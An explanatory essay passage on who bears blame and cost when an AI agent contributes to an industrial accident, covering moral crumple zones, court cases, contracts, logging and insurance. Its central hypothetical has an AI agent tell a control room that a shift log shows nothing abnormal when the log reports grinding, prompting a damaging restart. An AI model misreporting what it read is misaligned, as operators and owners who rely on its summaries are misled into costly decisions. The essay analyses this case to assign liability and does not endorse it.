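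The law can also make someone pay for damage without finding anyone at fault, as product liability does, but this doesn't settle who is to blame. If everyone took reasonable care and the machine still failed, there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true of many accidents without AI. The argument that nobody is to blame is strongest for controllers that keep learning while they run the plant. It is weaker for a language model with fixed weights, because engineers can test the version they install, although they can't foresee everything it will write.

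In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to a failure can be blamed for it despite having had little control. The blame falls on that person and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

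The aftermath of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona partly fits her description. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for weak safety management and for doing too little about its drivers' complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

That case also shows the main difficulty with the idea, which is that an operator can be both a convenient target and careless. The driver had been watching a video, and an attentive driver might well have avoided the collision. The term doesn't show how much of the blame an operator deserves. The nearest person doesn't always take the blame, either. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, while a jury acquitted the only Boeing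 employee on trial. Elish's cases show how misplaced blame arises, but they don't establish how common it is.

Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, because a company has more reason to blame the person who pressed the button when nobody clearly deserves the blame.

### An approved restart that wrecks the machine

Suppose a machine stops at night, and a field operator writes in the shift log that it was grinding as it slowed down. An AI agent reads the log and proposes a restart, telling the control room that the log contains nothing abnormal and that every start condition is met. The control room operator approves the restart after 20 seconds. The bearing seizes, and the damage costs 400,000 more than a new bearing would have.

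How much blame the operator deserves depends on what they could see and how much time they had. The approval was careless if the log was one click away, the procedure required the operator to read it, and this was the only request that night. But if the screen showed only the summary and this was the sixtieth request of the shift, the operator had almost no chance of catching the error. Blaming them would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

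The operator will probably not pay in either case. Employers usually bear the cost of their employees' ordinary mistakes. German courts, for example, generally excuse slight carelessness at work and divide the loss between employer and employee when it is moderate. But the operator could still lose their job, and if somebody had died, they might be prosecuted, as the Uber driver was.

The company that owns the machine bears the loss unless it can show that somebody else should pay. It also chose to use the agent and decided which actions needed approval and how many requests each operator received. If those choices contributed to the damage, a court may reduce what the company can recover.

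The owner can't shift the blame to the AI itself. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own false statement about fares. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. In the restart case, the AI misled the owner's employee rather than a customer, so the owner may have a claim against the AI's supplier.

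The **integrator** is the firm that connected the agent to the plant, wrote its instructions and designed the approval screen. The owner's strongest claim is often against the integrator, because it made specific decisions about this machine. Showing the log entry next to the summary would have taken little work and might have prevented the damage. The integrator could reply that the owner approved the design or refused to pay for a vibration sensor.

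The developer that trained the AI model may know nothing about the plant. Its terms of use often state that outputs can be wrong and limit how much it has to pay for damage. The owner would have a much stronger claim against the developer if it had advertised the model for this use, or had known that the model tended to misreport logs and had not disclosed it.

The owner's claim could also depend on whether the agent came with the machine. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ships' turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer has no product liability claim when a product damages only itself, and has to rely on the contract. Many US courts follow this rule outside shipping too. If the agent and the machine were sold as a single product, the rule may also block a product liability claim for damage the agent does to the machine. An owner who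 added the agent later could argue that it damaged separate property.

The contract may affect who bears the loss more than the division of fault does. Suppose an accident causes 400,000 in damage, and a court puts 60 per cent of the fault on the integrator and 40 per cent on the owner. The integrator's share is 240,000, but if the contract limits its liability to 100,000, the owner recovers only that amount and bears the remaining 300,000. The owner would recover no more if the integrator's share were 90 per cent. Owners therefore have more influence over how much they recover when they negotiate the contract than when they dispute fault after an accident.

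This version of the case probably has no responsibility gap, because identifiable people decided that operators would see only a summary. A gap could arise if the integrator had displayed the log, the owner had tested the agent thoroughly, the operator had read everything available, and the bearing had failed without warning. The loss would then be an ordinary accident, and the owner or its insurer would bear it.

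### Records that would settle the dispute

Each side's argument depends on facts that the plant's computers could record:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did anyone report the grinding before the restart? | The original log entry, with its time |
| Did the agent read the entry? | Every file and reading the agent retrieved |
| Did the agent misstate it? | The agent's exact output, saved at the time |
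| What could the operator see? | A copy of the screen, and what the operator opened |
| Did the operator have time to check? | The number and timing of that shift's requests |
| Had someone changed the agent? | The versions of the model, instructions and software |
| Did the restart destroy the machine? | Vibration and current data, and the broken bearing itself |

If the agent never received the log entry, investigators will suspect the connection that the integrator built. If it received the entry and reported the opposite, the model made the error, and the parties will dispute whether the screen should have exposed it. If the model was updated the week before, investigators will also ask who tested the new version.

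Saving the agent's output is more reliable than running the agent again. CISA and its partners note that language models usually include some randomness, so the same input can produce a different answer. Asking the agent to explain a finding is also unreliable, because both the finding and the explanation may be fabricated. The joint guidance recommends logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, when the AI starts a machine, the record may show only that the operator's account did so.

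Records also have to show who was in control at each moment. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, describes a 2023 accident at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland. Driverless trucks had lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator got out of his cab during the outage. As he was returning, the connection came back and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The article asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation and whether anyone could reconstruct the sequence of events.

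The author, Steve Yates, argues that an AI system's limits should be enforced locally and its decisions logged locally, so that both continue during an outage. He notes that a connection that is available 99.9 per cent of the time can still be down for almost nine hours a year. The principle is sound for any plant whose agent runs in the cloud, because an accident may include the loss of the connection.

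A company may also fail to report what its records show. According to NSPE, Cruise left out of a mandatory crash report that its car had dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, and this omission led to a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine. A copy of the log that none of the parties can edit would make such omissions easier to detect.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. The parties can take longer than that to agree on why a machine failed, and lawsuits can begin years later. After an accident, the owner should immediately stop any automatic deletion of logs and keep the broken parts.

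### What insurance is likely to cover

Equipment breakdown insurance typically covers sudden damage to a company's own machines, including damage from an operator's mistake, but excludes wear. In the restart case, the insurer might argue that the bearing had been wearing out for months. The owner would reply that the restart turned a cheap repair into an expensive one. If the insurer pays, it can usually take over the owner's claim against the integrator, so the records still matter.

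Liability insurance covers harm to others and matters more to the integrator. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. If an integrator's policy contains a broad exclusion, the integrator might have to pay a claim over a false summary out of its own funds, and a small firm might not have enough money. An owner should therefore check the integrator's policy as well as the contract's limit on liability.

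Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered policies since 2018 that pay when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. Public data on claims involving AI control of equipment are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether insurers consider an AI agent a greater risk than the operator it replaces.
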